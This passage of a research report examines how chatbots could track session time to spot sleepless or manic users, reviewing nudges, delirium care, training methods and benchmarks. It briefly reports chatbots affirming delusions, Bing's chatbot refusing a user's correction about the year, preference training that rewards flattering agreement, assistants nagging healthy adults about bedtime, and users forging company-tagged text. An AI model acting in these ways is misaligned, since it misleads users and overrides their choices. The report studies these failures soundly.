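The closest recent test in chatbots concerned the quality of replies. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each exchange to a second language model, usually from a different company. If that model finds a problem, such as flattery or overconfidence, a small label appears under the reply. The user can click the label for an explanation or ignore it.

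Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran the extension during their ordinary conversations for two weeks. Nearly all reported being more aware of possible harms from AI, but this did not necessarily visibly change how they used the chatbot. A time reminder could fail in the same way if a user learns that it is 05:40 and drives anyway. It would then matter more that the assistant also changes its advice.

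Elangovan and colleagues made each warning specific and highlighted the passage that triggered it, because people stop noticing vague, repeated warnings. A time reminder that gives the time of the first message is similarly specific, and the user can scroll up to check it. A label beside the reply would also interrupt the user less than a pop-up.

Badly timed interruptions annoy people even when they agree with the purpose. *FocusBuddy* (2026) tested a virtual pet on a water bottle that prompted desk workers to look after their health. Eight of the 20 participants complained about prompts that came while they were concentrating, for instance during a presentation or a hard problem. They did not object to the prompts themselves, but asked for changes such as a snooze button, quiet hours and a grace period after a break. An assistant could wait to give a reminder until the user finishes a draft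 or asks about something else, but it should not wait if the user is about to drive.

### Clocks and reorientation in hospital

Delirium is sudden confusion, often with poor attention and disorientation, and it is common among older people in hospital. Staff try to prevent it partly by telling patients where they are and what day it is. These reminders are meant to keep a person oriented, unlike the pop-ups, which are meant to make someone stop what they are doing.

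Inouye and colleagues published the best-known trial in 1999. They studied 852 hospital patients aged 70 or over, matching each patient on a ward that had a delirium prevention programme with a similar patient on an ordinary ward. Delirium developed in 9.9% of patients on the programme and 15.0% of the others. To keep patients oriented, staff used a board showing the day's schedule and the names of the care team, and talked to patients about their surroundings.

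But the programme also addressed poor sleep, immobility, dehydration, and problems with sight and hearing. Staff helped patients walk, gave them warm drinks at bedtime and reduced noise at night. So the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from orientation. Matching is also weaker than random assignment, because the wards may have differed in other ways. The programme did not significantly reduce the severity of delirium once it had begun.

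Burton and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of each measure separately in a 2021 Cochrane review. In 14 randomised trials with about 3,700 patients, programmes that combined several measures reduced delirium from 18.4% to 10.5%. The reviewers then used a statistical model to compare trials whose programmes contained different measures. Reorientation, mental stimulation and better sleep were each associated with less delirium. This is the best evidence that reorientation itself helps, but it is indirect, because hospitals that included reorientation may also have differed in staffing or in the care they gave.

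The patients in the hospital programmes were old and physically ill, and a person came to their bedside several times a day. Anxious or manic users are usually younger, and most of the patients in the chatbot case reports were not disoriented. The user most like the hospital patients is someone who has been awake for several nights and is becoming confused. For that person, the hospital programmes are a reason to combine the date with help to sleep and contact with other people, since no one has shown that a clock alone would be enough.

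### Reality orientation and its critics

Dementia care staff have used a method called reality orientation since the mid-twentieth century. They repeat the day, date and place, in group classes or throughout the day, and put up clocks, calendars and signs. In a 2000 Cochrane review, Spector and colleagues pooled six small randomised trials with 125 participants and found benefits for cognition and behaviour. Cognitive tests often include questions about the date, so part of the cognitive gain may come from practice at answering those questions.

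Critics object that correction can be cruel. A woman who is waiting for her husband may grieve again each time a nurse tells her he died years ago, and she will forget it by evening. The social worker Naomi Feil developed an alternative called validation therapy, in which carers respond to the feeling behind what a person says and do not argue about the facts.

This objection carries less weight for most chatbot users. A sleepless user can generally remember a correction and act on it, and learning when a session began is rarely painful. The correction could still embarrass someone or start an argument, especially if the assistant keeps repeating it. Feil's approach is also riskier for a chatbot than for a nurse, since chatbots have affirmed patients' delusions. An assistant can acknowledge that a user feels the night has flown by without agreeing that only an hour has passed.

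### Watching the clock in bed

Knowing the time can harm people with insomnia. In two experiments published in 2007, Tang, Schmidt and Harvey asked some volunteers to keep checking a clock while trying to fall asleep. These volunteers worried more and reported taking longer to fall asleep than volunteers who did not watch a clock. In the experiment with insomnia patients, the comparison group watched a similar display whose digits did not show the time, so the difference seems to come from knowing the time rather than from looking at a lit screen.

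The researchers told people to check the time repeatedly, which is a much stronger reminder than one remark from an assistant. But a person who writes to a chatbot at 03:00 because they cannot sleep is in nearly the same position as these volunteers. If the assistant mentions the hour in every reply, the person may start working out how little of the night is left. Therapists often advise people with insomnia to turn the clock to the wall for this reason.

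An assistant can act on the time without mentioning it to such a user. It can keep its replies short, avoid starting a new project and suggest putting the phone away. If the user asks for the time, the assistant should answer truthfully. Someone who is wide awake at 03:00, full of plans and not trying to sleep is unlikely to lie in bed counting the hours, so these experiments give little reason to withhold the time from them.

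## Arguments over tracking time independently of what the user says

An assistant that tactfully avoids mentioning the hour to someone lying awake at 03:00 still has to know the time. It could learn this from its own record or from the user, and the two may conflict. Few people seem to have written about which one the assistant should trust. Two of the four positions set out here are constructed, and the other two extend views that clinicians, developers and lawmakers hold on related questions.

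### Four positions

The simplest policy is to accept the user's account. If the user with the funding application says they have worked for an hour or two, the assistant assumes they have. Nobody seems to defend this as a rule, but *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, describes something similar as common practice. According to the paper, many assistants treat respect for autonomy as doing what the prompt asks unless a safety rule prevents it, and they avoid unsolicited advice.

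*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from a written specification, offers a related but more principled argument for deferring to users. One of its principles is that a model should treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, because they have to live with the results. But that principle applies to people's choices, not their beliefs about what time it is. The best evidence for following the user comes from the disputes between users and chatbots over what year it was, in which the users were right.

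An assistant could instead keep an independent record of time and mention it only when asked. This position is also hypothetical, although some people hold parts of it. One user of OpenAI's forum asked for a model with "time memory", and many Claude users wanted fewer remarks about bedtime. Such an assistant would answer questions about time correctly and never give an unprompted false alarm.

Several clinicians and one developer come close to proposing that the assistant keep the record and speak up when it sees other signs of trouble. In April 2026, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argued in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that harm can build up over a long exchange, partly through lost sleep, even if no single reply is unsafe. They suggested that tracking this build-up could help an assistant direct people to human support earlier. Karthik Sarma hopes to find markers in chat logs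 that identify people in an acute crisis, so that companies could restrict their access or alert a child's parents. But he told UCSF, "We need data to establish those decision points."

The developer Anthropic has a rule about mania that comes close to this policy. The July 2026 prompt in its *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) also tells Claude to stay alert for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops. Neither the prompt nor the clinicians call for a model to track session length.

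The remaining position is that the interface should keep track of time and the model should not. OpenAI's pop-up works this way. The time limits described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), which summarises a US bill on children's use of chatbots, would too. The sponsors want parents to be able to limit their children's time because long conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift", and they say the limits would not affect how the chatbot functions. ITIF calls the bill flawed but supports its emphasis on controls that parents set. None of these groups argues that a model should not know the time, so this report constructed that part of the position.

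The positions lead to different replies at 05:40:

| Position | If the user asks how long they have been writing | If the user asks for the driving route |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's account | "An hour or two, as you said" | Gives the route |
| Keep a record, speak when asked | "Since 10:40 yesterday, with a three-hour break" | Gives the route |
| Keep a record, speak on other signs | "Since 10:40 yesterday, with a three-hour break" | Asks about sleep, if the request counts as a sign |
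| Leave time to the interface | Does not know; suggests checking the app | Gives the route; a pop-up may appear |

If tracking time is left to the interface, the assistant may contradict it. A pop-up could show that the user started at 10:40 the day before, while the assistant congratulates them on a productive couple of hours. The user would then have to decide which to believe, and the assistant's reply matches their own sense of how much time has passed.

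### Can an impaired user correct the time?

The main argument for keeping an independent record of time is that people whose sense of time is impaired are the least able to correct it. Sleep loss or mania can affect their estimate of the time but not a clock, so the assistant should go by the clock when the two conflict.

The argument is right that an assistant should track clock time independently of what the user says, but it is more complicated than it needs to be. A working clock is more accurate than anyone's guess, including that of a rested person who has been absorbed in a task, so an assistant can trust a good timestamp without first deciding that the user is impaired.

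An assistant should decide whether to trust a time based on where it came from. It would be dangerous to decide first whether the user is confused. If an assistant treated disagreement about the date as evidence of confusion, and then ignored the user because of that confusion, no user could correct it when its own date was wrong. Bing's chatbot behaved much like this when it blamed a virus for the year shown on a user's phone.

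The argument also exaggerates how helpless people are. Most tired or manic users can read the clock on their phone but may have no reason to look, and a single mention of the time would give them one.

Session length is harder to check than the current time, because a phone doesn't show when the conversation started. The user has to remember or scroll back, and some chat apps may not show when each message arrived. An independent record is therefore most useful for tracking session length. But the record covers only messages, so "you first wrote at 10:40 yesterday" is safer to say than "you have been working for nineteen hours". The user may have slept for part of that time, or someone else may have been using the account.

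The argument for tracking time independently of the user fails for sleep, because a clock doesn't record when someone sleeps. Unless the user has connected a sleep tracker, the assistant has to ask how much they slept, even though people often misreport this and impairment may make the user's answer less reliable. An accurate answer may not rule out mania either, since one of the patients in the case reports became manic while sleeping about eight hours a night.

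### When the record or its reading is wrong

#### Time zones and faulty clocks

If a user in Tokyo starts writing at 10:40 on a Tuesday in January and is still writing at 05:40 on Wednesday, a server that stamps messages in London time records 01:40 and 20:40 on Tuesday. An assistant that used the second timestamp as the user's local time would mistake early morning for evening. But it could still calculate correctly that nineteen hours had passed, because both timestamps are nine hours behind Tokyo time.

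A clock that is always ten minutes fast still gives the correct session length, because subtracting the start time from the end time cancels the error. The result is wrong if the error changes during the session, for instance when daylight saving begins or the user flies to another time zone. Software can avoid this by storing every time in one universal standard and converting it only for display.

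An assistant can therefore be more confident about how much time has passed than about what time it is. If a user disputes the hour, the assistant can say where it got the time and ask what the user's phone shows. Checking the phone protects the user if the assistant's timestamp is wrong, and lets a confused user discover their own mistake.

The model also needs a way to verify that a timestamp is real. In its July prompt, Anthropic warns Claude that users can add tagged text to their own messages and attribute it to the company. Anthropic also attaches its own notes to users' messages, including one that helps Claude follow its instructions in long conversations. A timestamp could arrive the same way, but if the model cannot distinguish it from a forged one, it may reasonably distrust both.

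#### People who are awake for ordinary reasons

Night workers, new parents and people with insomnia all write to assistants at 04:00. In an opinion article in Undark (2025), researchers at the institute Data & Society report that people turn to chatbots in "late-night loneliness" and spikes of anxiety. Teenagers are even more likely to be awake and online at night. *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) describes a study of 657 American adolescents, more than half of whom used their phones overnight on school nights.

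These numbers are a good reason never to treat the hour alone as a sign of trouble. The rest of the record can help distinguish some cases. A parent who asks about a baby's rash at 03:10 and returns at 05:00 has sent a few messages with a long gap between them, unlike someone whose session began the previous morning. A nurse on a quiet ward could write all night, but their session would probably start in the evening. Mentioning the hour to someone with insomnia could make it harder for them to fall asleep.

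A person who is awake for an ordinary reason may still be unfit to drive. The new parent may be more tired than anyone else in these examples. If they ask for directions to a town two hours away, the assistant should ask about sleep for the same reason it would ask the user with the funding application, even if it does not suspect an illness.

Unnecessary remarks also make people less likely to listen to later ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez collected complaints about Claude's bedtime advice, and correct timestamps would remove one of them. But a correct remark can still be unwelcome, especially when the user is hearing it for the third time.

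#### Stories set at another hour

A user writing a ghost story may tell the assistant that it is midnight on Christmas Eve when it is really a Tuesday afternoon in June, and correcting them would make no sense. If a character says, "I haven't slept for two days," a model looking for signs of sleep loss could mistake this for a statement about the user. Similar mistakes could occur when someone translates an old letter or asks for help with a computer log from last year.

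The assistant can keep track of two times, one for the story and one for the user. If it is midnight in the story, the assistant's record still shows when the user started writing. The assistant needs the user's time only when a request affects something outside the story, such as a real journey, and it can then ask whether the user means themselves rather than a character.

Some people will start to believe the story. A fictional tone does not show that the user is safe, since the 26-year-old woman who was looking for her dead brother encouraged ChatGPT to use "magical realism energy". But in her case the assistant needed to ask whether she thought the story was real, which it could not have learned from a clock.

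### Adults who choose to stay up

Adults may work through the night if they want to, and they do not owe an assistant an explanation. Interference can also backfire. *Position* cites research showing that heavy-handed guidance can provoke resistance. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which examines how models respond to vulnerable users, says that overly restrictive replies encourage people to leave or find ways around them. If users respond by hiding their sleepless nights, the assistant loses its only source of information about their sleep.

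*Adaptive Capitulation* also makes the opposite criticism, that uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care. It says existing alignment methods mostly treat the matter as a choice between safety and autonomy, without specifying the options in between.

One option is for the assistant to say once how much time has passed and then help. *SIGMA* recommends much the same for risks in general, with the model pointing out any risk the person may not have considered and then respecting their choice. Telling a user that they first wrote at 10:40 yesterday doesn't take any decision away from them. It may let them make one they had missed, since a person who meant to work for two hours and worked for most of a day did not choose to do so.

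John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn them, a bystander may pull them back, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

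A manic user or a healthy one engrossed in a funding application could easily fall under Mill's exception, but an assistant would have trouble judging which users do. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages in very different mental states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. This is a good reason to let the assistant only warn and ask questions, and not end a session because it thinks the user has lost the capacity to decide.

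*Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, raises the question of when a system may resist what a person wants now for the sake of their longer-term good, and who has the standing to decide what that good is. People who have had mania before can answer this for themselves by setting quiet hours while they are well. For everyone else there is no agreed answer, and an assistant that nags a healthy adult about bedtime is assuming authority nobody gave it.

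The drive is different because it can kill other people. Even so, refusing to give the route would achieve little, since the user could get it from any map app within seconds. Asking about sleep and suggesting the train could influence the user before they set off.

### A record of someone's nights

Several weeks of message times alone could suggest insomnia, a new baby, a change of job or the start of a manic episode, which the user may not have told anyone about.

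The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a related objection in July 2026 to the CHATBOT Act, which would make companies offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations and activity. The group warned that such archives would attract hackers, identity thieves and people pursuing lawsuits, and that a family dispute or a stolen password could expose them. The objection concerns minors and whole conversations, but a list of an adult's sleepless nights could also be damaging, for example in a custody case.

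The software can measure how long a session has lasted using only the times of its messages, and it can discard the calculation when the session ends. Companies may already store those times, as Anthropic does, so letting the model see them adds little to what the company holds. Letting the model record a conclusion, such as "possible mania", and bring it into later conversations would be more intrusive.

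A record that lasts one session cannot show use growing over several weeks, as the Danish man's did. An operator that wants to notice such changes has to keep weeks of data about every user, including the great majority who are well.

Asking users first would reduce the problem. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring people's motivations from their behaviour, recommends explicit consent, control over what the system collects, and openness about how its inferences affect its output. It also treats being "perceived" by an AI as a risk in itself and recommends that future systems learn when not to share an insight. A user told that they have written after 02:00 on nine of the last twelve nights may feel watched even if they agree that it is true.

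People who know they have bipolar disorder would probably gain the most from a long record, and they have a reason to turn it on. But like quiet hours, an optional record would miss most people in a first episode.

### How many overnight users show signs of mania?

Even if an assistant spoke up only when there were other signs of trouble, most of the people it spoke to could still be well, as with the wristband forecasts.

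In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. At that number, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week.

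OpenAI's estimates are based on signs in messages, not diagnoses. OpenAI calls the conversations hard to detect and says its estimates may change significantly as its methods and users change. No outside group has published a comparable count for ChatGPT that could confirm the figure.

Now suppose that 60% of the people who show these signs have an overnight session in a given week, compared with 3% of everyone else. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration. Suppose also that there is some further sign, such as grand plans that arrive faster than the user can type them, which appears in half of the affected group and 1% of the others. These figures are assumed as well, and they make the sign 50 times likelier in the affected group. Finally, assume that the sign is independent of overnight use, meaning that within each group it is no more common among people who are up all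 night. For a million weekly users, the numbers are:

| | Show possible signs of psychosis or mania | Do not | Share who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 700 | 999,300 | 0.07% |
| With an overnight session | 420 | 29,979 | 1.4% |
| With an overnight session and the further sign | 210 | 300 | 41% |

An overnight session makes the signs about 20 times more likely, but almost 99% of people who have one do not show them. Among people who also have the second clue, 41% show the signs, so the assistant would still be wrong about more than half of the people it suspected. It would also miss 490 of the 700, because they slept at night, lacked the second clue, or both.

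OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its own detection, which it compares to testing for a rare disease.

#### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The share with both clues depends heavily on the assumption that 3% of other users have an overnight session. It would rise from 41% to 68% if the rate were 1%, and fall to 17% if it were 10%.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common night use is among young people. It uses data from a parental monitoring app on 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17. Over about seven months, 12.5% of them used an AI app at least once between 22:00 and 04:00, and the figure was 22.2% among those aged 15 to 17. Two-thirds of the sample never used an AI app, and 39% of those who did used one at least once during those hours.

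That is far above 3%, but it includes anyone who typed for a minute at 22:30 on one night in seven months. An overnight session in a particular week must be much rarer. The study also included no adults, so the true figure for ChatGPT's users could be above or below 3%.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. People who are up all night for ordinary reasons may also be excited about a project or write in a rush. If the further sign appears in 5% of the unaffected overnight users instead of 1%, the share drops from 41% to 12%. The calculation may also count the same evidence twice, because OpenAI's 0.07% is based on what people write, and a sign taken from the same messages may partly repeat the reason for placing someone in the affected group.

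#### When a remark is still worth making

Whether the assistant should speak depends on what it would say as well as on the odds. With an overnight session as the only clue, a remark about mania would reach 71 unaffected people for each affected one, so it would be justified only if it helped that one person more than it bothered the other 71 combined. With both clues, there are about three unaffected people for every two affected, so a modest benefit could be enough.

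Advice about lost sleep is more likely to be apt than advice about mania, because it also applies to people who are not manic. Someone who has been awake for 22 hours should not make a two-hour drive, whether they are manic, anxious or behind with an application. The share of people with an overnight session who are short of sleep is surely much higher than 1.4%, though the nurse who slept all day shows that it is not 100%. Before a drive, the assistant can ask about sleep based on the record and the request alone, and mention mania only to users who have given it a better reason.

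## How time anchoring could be trained and evaluated

Before the user with the funding application drives off at dawn, an assistant should ask whether they have slept, but it should not ask a rested nurse who wants help with a rota. To tell these cases apart, a model needs a usable record of time and training in when to act on it. Researchers have worked on both, though mostly with questions about trains, films and deadlines.

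### Four ways to supply the time

Software can give a model a timestamp on every message, the gap since the previous message, a running total for the session, or a clock tool, and each leaves the model a different amount of arithmetic. In the example, a model with timestamps has to subtract 10:40 on Tuesday from 05:40 on Wednesday to get the elapsed time, and compare neighbouring timestamps to find the three-hour break. A model that sees only gaps has to add them up, all 79 of them in a conversation of 80 messages. A running total needs no arithmetic. A model with a clock tool has to subtract an earlier reading, if it has one, from the current one.

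| Input | Arithmetic left to the model | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp on every message | One subtraction, plus a search for breaks | About 20 characters a message | Wrong time zone; the start is lost if early messages no longer fit in the context window |
| Gap before each message | A long addition | A few characters a message | No clock time; one missing gap spoils the total |
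| Running session total | None | The software must store the start and define a break | Counts a night's sleep as use, or restarts after a short pause |
| Clock tool | A subtraction, if there is an earlier reading | An extra step and a short delay | The model doesn't call it, or relies on an old reading |

Software can guard against a wrong time zone by including the offset from universal time in each timestamp, so that 05:40 in Tokyo appears as 05:40+09:00. If the offset changes, the user has probably travelled.

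A session that resumes the next day causes a different error. Suppose a user writes from 21:00 to 23:00, sleeps, and returns at 08:00. Subtracting the first timestamp from the last gives eleven hours, although they wrote for only two. Software can restart the total after a long silence, but if two hours is long enough, the count in the earlier example restarts at 21:00. At 05:40 it would show 8 hours and 40 minutes, leaving out the user's whole first day of work.

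It would be sensible to put a local timestamp on every message and add a short note to the latest one, such as "first message Tuesday 10:40; longest break since then 3 hours". The note spares the model most of the arithmetic and shows how much unbroken sleep the user could have had. The software should put the note where users cannot type. When Cheng and colleagues tested open models, they put the time inside the marker that opens each message, which only the software writes. They couldn't do this with commercial models, so they put the time in the message text, where a user could type a false time.

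Models need training in when time matters as well as a better format, because most models in that study did no better when they were told the gap outright.

### Training a model to notice a gap

Das developed a training method, called TIME, that teaches a model to reason briefly when something has changed, such as the time, and not at length before every reply. Das applied it to four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. The original weights stayed fixed and only a small set of added weights changed, so one workstation could handle the training. It had four stages:

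1. **Format.** With 2,188 single exchanges, the model learns to read timestamps and to reason in short bursts.
2. **Gaps.** Another 4,745 conversations, each with two turns, introduce silences and the first ticks, the turns that contain only a timestamp. The model learns to revise its assumptions after a silence, and that sometimes it need not say anything.
3. **Restraint.** In 4,147 longer conversations with more ticks, the model learns when to skip the reasoning and how to adjust its tone and length.
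4. **Variety.** The last stage uses only 128 conversations, chosen by hand to differ as much as possible. They include late-night coding, therapy and hostile rants. Every update uses all 128 at once, so the model is less likely to pick up the habits of one topic instead of the intended behaviour.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the examples for the first three stages, starting from samples Das had selected. If the final stage ran slightly too long, the models began to repeat themselves endlessly, so Das kept the last version before this happened. For the largest model, that was after only 18 updates.

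#### The TIMEBench results

Das tested the models on TIMEBench, a set of 77 short conversations in seven categories. A model writes only the final reply, ten times for each conversation. GPT-5.2 then marks each reply as a pass or a fail. It sees the reply and a description of what counts as success, but not the conversation or its timestamps. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

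| Category | Example of the task | Qwen3 with reasoning | After TIME training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a timeline | Calculate that 475 days separate two messages | 60% | 64% |
| Invalid times | Notice a message dated 30 February | 32% | 53% |
| Adapting to time | Notice that a 17:00 deadline is three minutes away | 26% | 76% |
| Context from the date | Realise that the user is shopping for Christmas | 44% | 76% |
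| Implausible jumps | Notice that a century has passed between messages | 4% | 45% |
| Long silences | Allow for changes since the user last wrote | 4% | 58% |
| Time zones | Infer a stopover in Chicago from the offset | 93% | 82% |

The overall score rose from 37% to 65%. The smallest model improved from 30% to 53%, well above the largest untrained model. The training mostly taught the models to notice time. The 32-billion-parameter model's ability to calculate with dates hardly changed, and its handling of time zones got slightly worse. This fits the earlier finding that untrained Qwen3 models seldom mention the time in their reasoning.

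Das also tested the largest model after each stage. Its score on long silences rose from 4% to 59% after the second stage, fell to 45% after the third and recovered to 58% after the fourth. Das suggests that pressure to hold back can suppress useful responses. Similarly, a company that trains an assistant to stop nagging people about bedtime could end up with one that ignores a nineteen-hour session.

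TIMEBench is a weak guide to how such an assistant would treat a sleepless user. In several categories, a model passes even if it mentions the time only in its reasoning. In one printed example, the model's reasoning describes 30 February as not a real date and probably a placeholder, but its answer doesn't tell the user this. That may be fine for a question about statistics, but a model that gave the driving route and mentioned the nineteen hours only in its reasoning would have failed the user.

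No category is devoted to users who write for many hours without a break or to users who dispute the timestamp. Each category has only 11 conversations, so the category scores are imprecise. The 95% interval for long silences, for example, runs from 40% to 75%. Das designed both the training and the test, used only Qwen3 models and did not evaluate safety. Still, the results show that a modest amount of targeted training can change whether a model responds to the passage of time, and the method could include conversations in which users misjudge how much time has passed.

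### Models that take in time continuously

Ticks give a text model occasional evidence that time is passing, while some newer speech and video models receive it constantly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a model that alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text and producing 200 milliseconds of output. Silence therefore takes up space in its input, as speech does, and the company says the model has "a direct sense of elapsed time".

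To measure this, the company built an internal test called TimeSpeak, which gives a model credit only if it starts speaking at the time the user set and conveys the expected meaning. In one example, a user practising breathing asks for a reminder to breathe in and out every four seconds. According to URIBurner's *Interaction Models*, a third-party summary, the company's model scored 64.7 and OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 4.3.

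Such a model could speak up during a silence, while an ordinary chat model has to wait for the next message. It could also answer "how long did that take me?" without timestamps, as long as the start was still in its context. But a whole night is much harder to hold in context than seconds or minutes. A nineteen-hour session contains 342,000 steps of 200 milliseconds, and Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that very long sessions still need careful management. An hourly tick would cover the same period in 19 short turns.

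A model that knew it had listened for exactly forty minutes would still need a clock to know that it was 05:40. For long sessions, a continuous model therefore needs the same dated record as a text model, and it needs to learn when interrupting is worthwhile. TimeSpeak doesn't test that judgement, because the user decides in advance when the model should speak. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) invites outside researchers to develop independent evaluations and safety methods for real-time models.

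### Teaching the behaviour with preferences

Unlike supervised training, which uses only good replies, preference training pairs each good reply with a worse one. This is useful here because the wrong reply is such an easy mistake to make. In the example, the preferred reply would mention that the user first wrote at 10:40 the previous day and ask whether they have slept. The rejected reply would congratulate them on a productive couple of hours and give the route.

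A developer should then reuse the same text with timestamps only 20 minutes apart and swap the labels, so that the preferred reply gives the route and the rejected one brings up sleep unnecessarily. A model that always or never mentioned sleep would get half of these pairs wrong, because getting both versions right requires using the timestamps.

For each pair, the version of direct preference optimisation that Cheng and colleagues used minimises

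loss = −log σ(β × (a − b) − δ)

Here a is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply, b is the same quantity for the rejected reply, and β is a scaling factor. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin δ is larger when the human raters agree more.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has so far produced a difference of 10 between a and b. If the raters were evenly split, δ is 0 and the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. If they were unanimous, δ is 1.5 and the loss is −log σ(−0.5), or 0.97, so training pushes the model harder to separate the two replies.

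This would suit remarks about sleep, because many cases have no agreed answer. Raters would probably all want the assistant to ask about sleep before a user who has been awake for nineteen hours starts a long drive. They might disagree about a new parent who is up at 04:00 and wants a recipe. With a margin, training would affect the assistant's behavior strongly in the driving case and only weakly in the recipe case.

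#### If training rewards agreement

The outcome of preference training depends on who chooses the preferred reply. A user who believes they have worked for an hour or two may well prefer the assistant that agrees, so an assistant trained on users' own ratings could learn to say "as you said, an hour or two" even when the timestamps clearly show otherwise. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) cites research showing that training on human preferences pushes models to agree with users at the expense of the truth, and evidence that training a model to be warmer makes it more likely to endorse false beliefs.

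For direct questions about time, developers can grade replies with a program instead of relying on opinion. The program calculates the session length and checks whether the reply gives it. But some training examples must contain a wrong record and a user who is right, such as a user in Tokyo whose messages are stamped with London time. Otherwise the model may learn never to accept a correction, and repeat the behaviour of the Bing chatbot, which insisted on the wrong year after a user corrected it.

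#### If training rewards concern

Rewarding concern could cause the opposite problem. Suppose clinicians rate only conversations with people who are unwell, and prefer replies that recommend rest. The model would score well by recommending rest to everybody. Long conversations, late hours and excited messages would all prompt that advice, because nothing in the training would show that most people who write at night are fine.

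Raters should therefore also see conversations with night workers, students and people in other time zones. Some raters should come from these groups, since they know what an unnecessary remark feels like. Raters should judge whole conversations as well as single replies, because a user who welcomes the first question about sleep may be irritated by the third.

### Existing tests with delusional or manic users

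The main mental-health tests for chatbots would not show whether this training had worked. They measure how a model responds to delusions and danger, but not whether it keeps track of time.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) presents psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each. The simulated user starts with everyday feelings such as loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusion, becomes more convinced of it and finally asks for help with something harmful. A second language model scores how far the chatbot confirmed the delusion, whether it helped with the harmful request, and whether it suggested seeking support. None of these scores concerns time or sleep. The four conversations printed in the paper have no timestamps, and none of the users in them says how much they have slept. One user hears a humming sound "at night", but the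 chatbot doesn't ask about sleep.

Half of the scripts stated the delusion and the harmful plan openly, while the other half hid them behind ordinary requests. The eight models tested suggested support an average of 2.9 times out of a possible six in the open scripts and 1.6 times in the hidden ones, though developers have since released newer models. The example's cheerful request for directions at 05:40 is also a hidden case, because without a timestamp it would contain almost no sign of a problem.

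*DelusionEval* scores real conversations for 16 behaviours in five categories: flattery, delusion, claims about the relationship, helping with harm and discouraging harm. None of the categories covers time or sleep. According to the paper, Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench scores simulated conversations for nine kinds of behaviour. Its stated subject is flattery and delusion.

Two newer studies improve the design of such tests in other ways. *Lost in Delusion* uses matched conversations to separate the effect of a user's delusion from the effect of their distress. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that existing designs cannot detect a gradual decline, and looks at users before psychosis becomes acute.

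Adding timestamps to these tests would help, but two problems would remain. Psychosis-bench and *DelusionEval* contain no comparison group of well users, so a model that told everyone to get some sleep would lose no points for it. Longer sessions in real chat logs also usually contain more text, which itself affects replies. When *DelusionEval* added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. To measure the effect of time, a test has to change the timestamps while keeping the messages the same.

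### A proposed evaluation

Nobody has yet run the design proposed here. Its central idea comes from Cheng and colleagues, who gave the same conversation three different gaps before the last message. This design varies the length of the whole session instead. The timestamps run from 05:20 to 05:40 in one version and from 10:40 the previous day to 05:40 in the other. Every word stays the same, so a consistent difference between the replies must come from the timestamps.

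The text has to be short enough to fit into 20 minutes. At the typing and reading speeds Cheng and colleagues assumed, a user needs about 13 minutes to write 12 messages of 20 words and read 12 replies of 120 words. If the 12 messages are spread evenly over nineteen hours, they are about an hour and three-quarters apart, which is long enough for a nap but not for a night's sleep. The text must also avoid phrases such as "good morning" that would fit only one version.

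#### Framing and state

The same sentence can be true in one version and false in the other, so the evaluation needs only three forms of the user's last message:

| What the user says | Timestamps span 20 minutes | Timestamps span 19 hours |
|---|---|---|
| "I first messaged you about twenty minutes ago" | True | False |
| Nothing about time | Absent | Absent |
| "I first messaged you yesterday morning" | False | True |

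The wording refers to messages because the record covers only messages. Someone who says "I've been working since yesterday" could be right even if they opened the chat 20 minutes ago.

Clinicians would write each conversation for four kinds of user. The calm user gives no sign of trouble, and the anxious one worries about the meeting. The manic user describes more grand plans with each message and says that sleep can wait. The sleepless user is exhausted and mentions being up all night. Combining the four kinds of user with two session lengths and three framings gives 24 versions of each conversation.

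Half of the conversations should end with a request that lack of sleep makes dangerous, such as the drive, and half with a harmless one, such as shortening a paragraph. Clinicians and ordinary users would judge which versions need a remark. After 20 minutes, a sleepless driver needs one, but a calm user who wants a paragraph shortened doesn't. If the judges disagree about a case, the evaluators should leave it out of the score, as Cheng and colleagues did.

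#### Controls

Three further sets of conversations would catch models that rely on crude rules:

- **Night shift.** A nurse says early on that they slept all day, writes through the night and asks about a rota. A reminder to sleep is a false alarm.
- **Time zone.** The software stamps messages in London time for a user in Tokyo. When the user says that their phone shows 14:40 and not 05:40, the assistant should accept the hour but keep the session length, which is still correct.
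- **Fiction.** A character in the user's story has been awake for two days, and the user asks for the next scene. The assistant should write it without telling the user to rest.

#### Four scores

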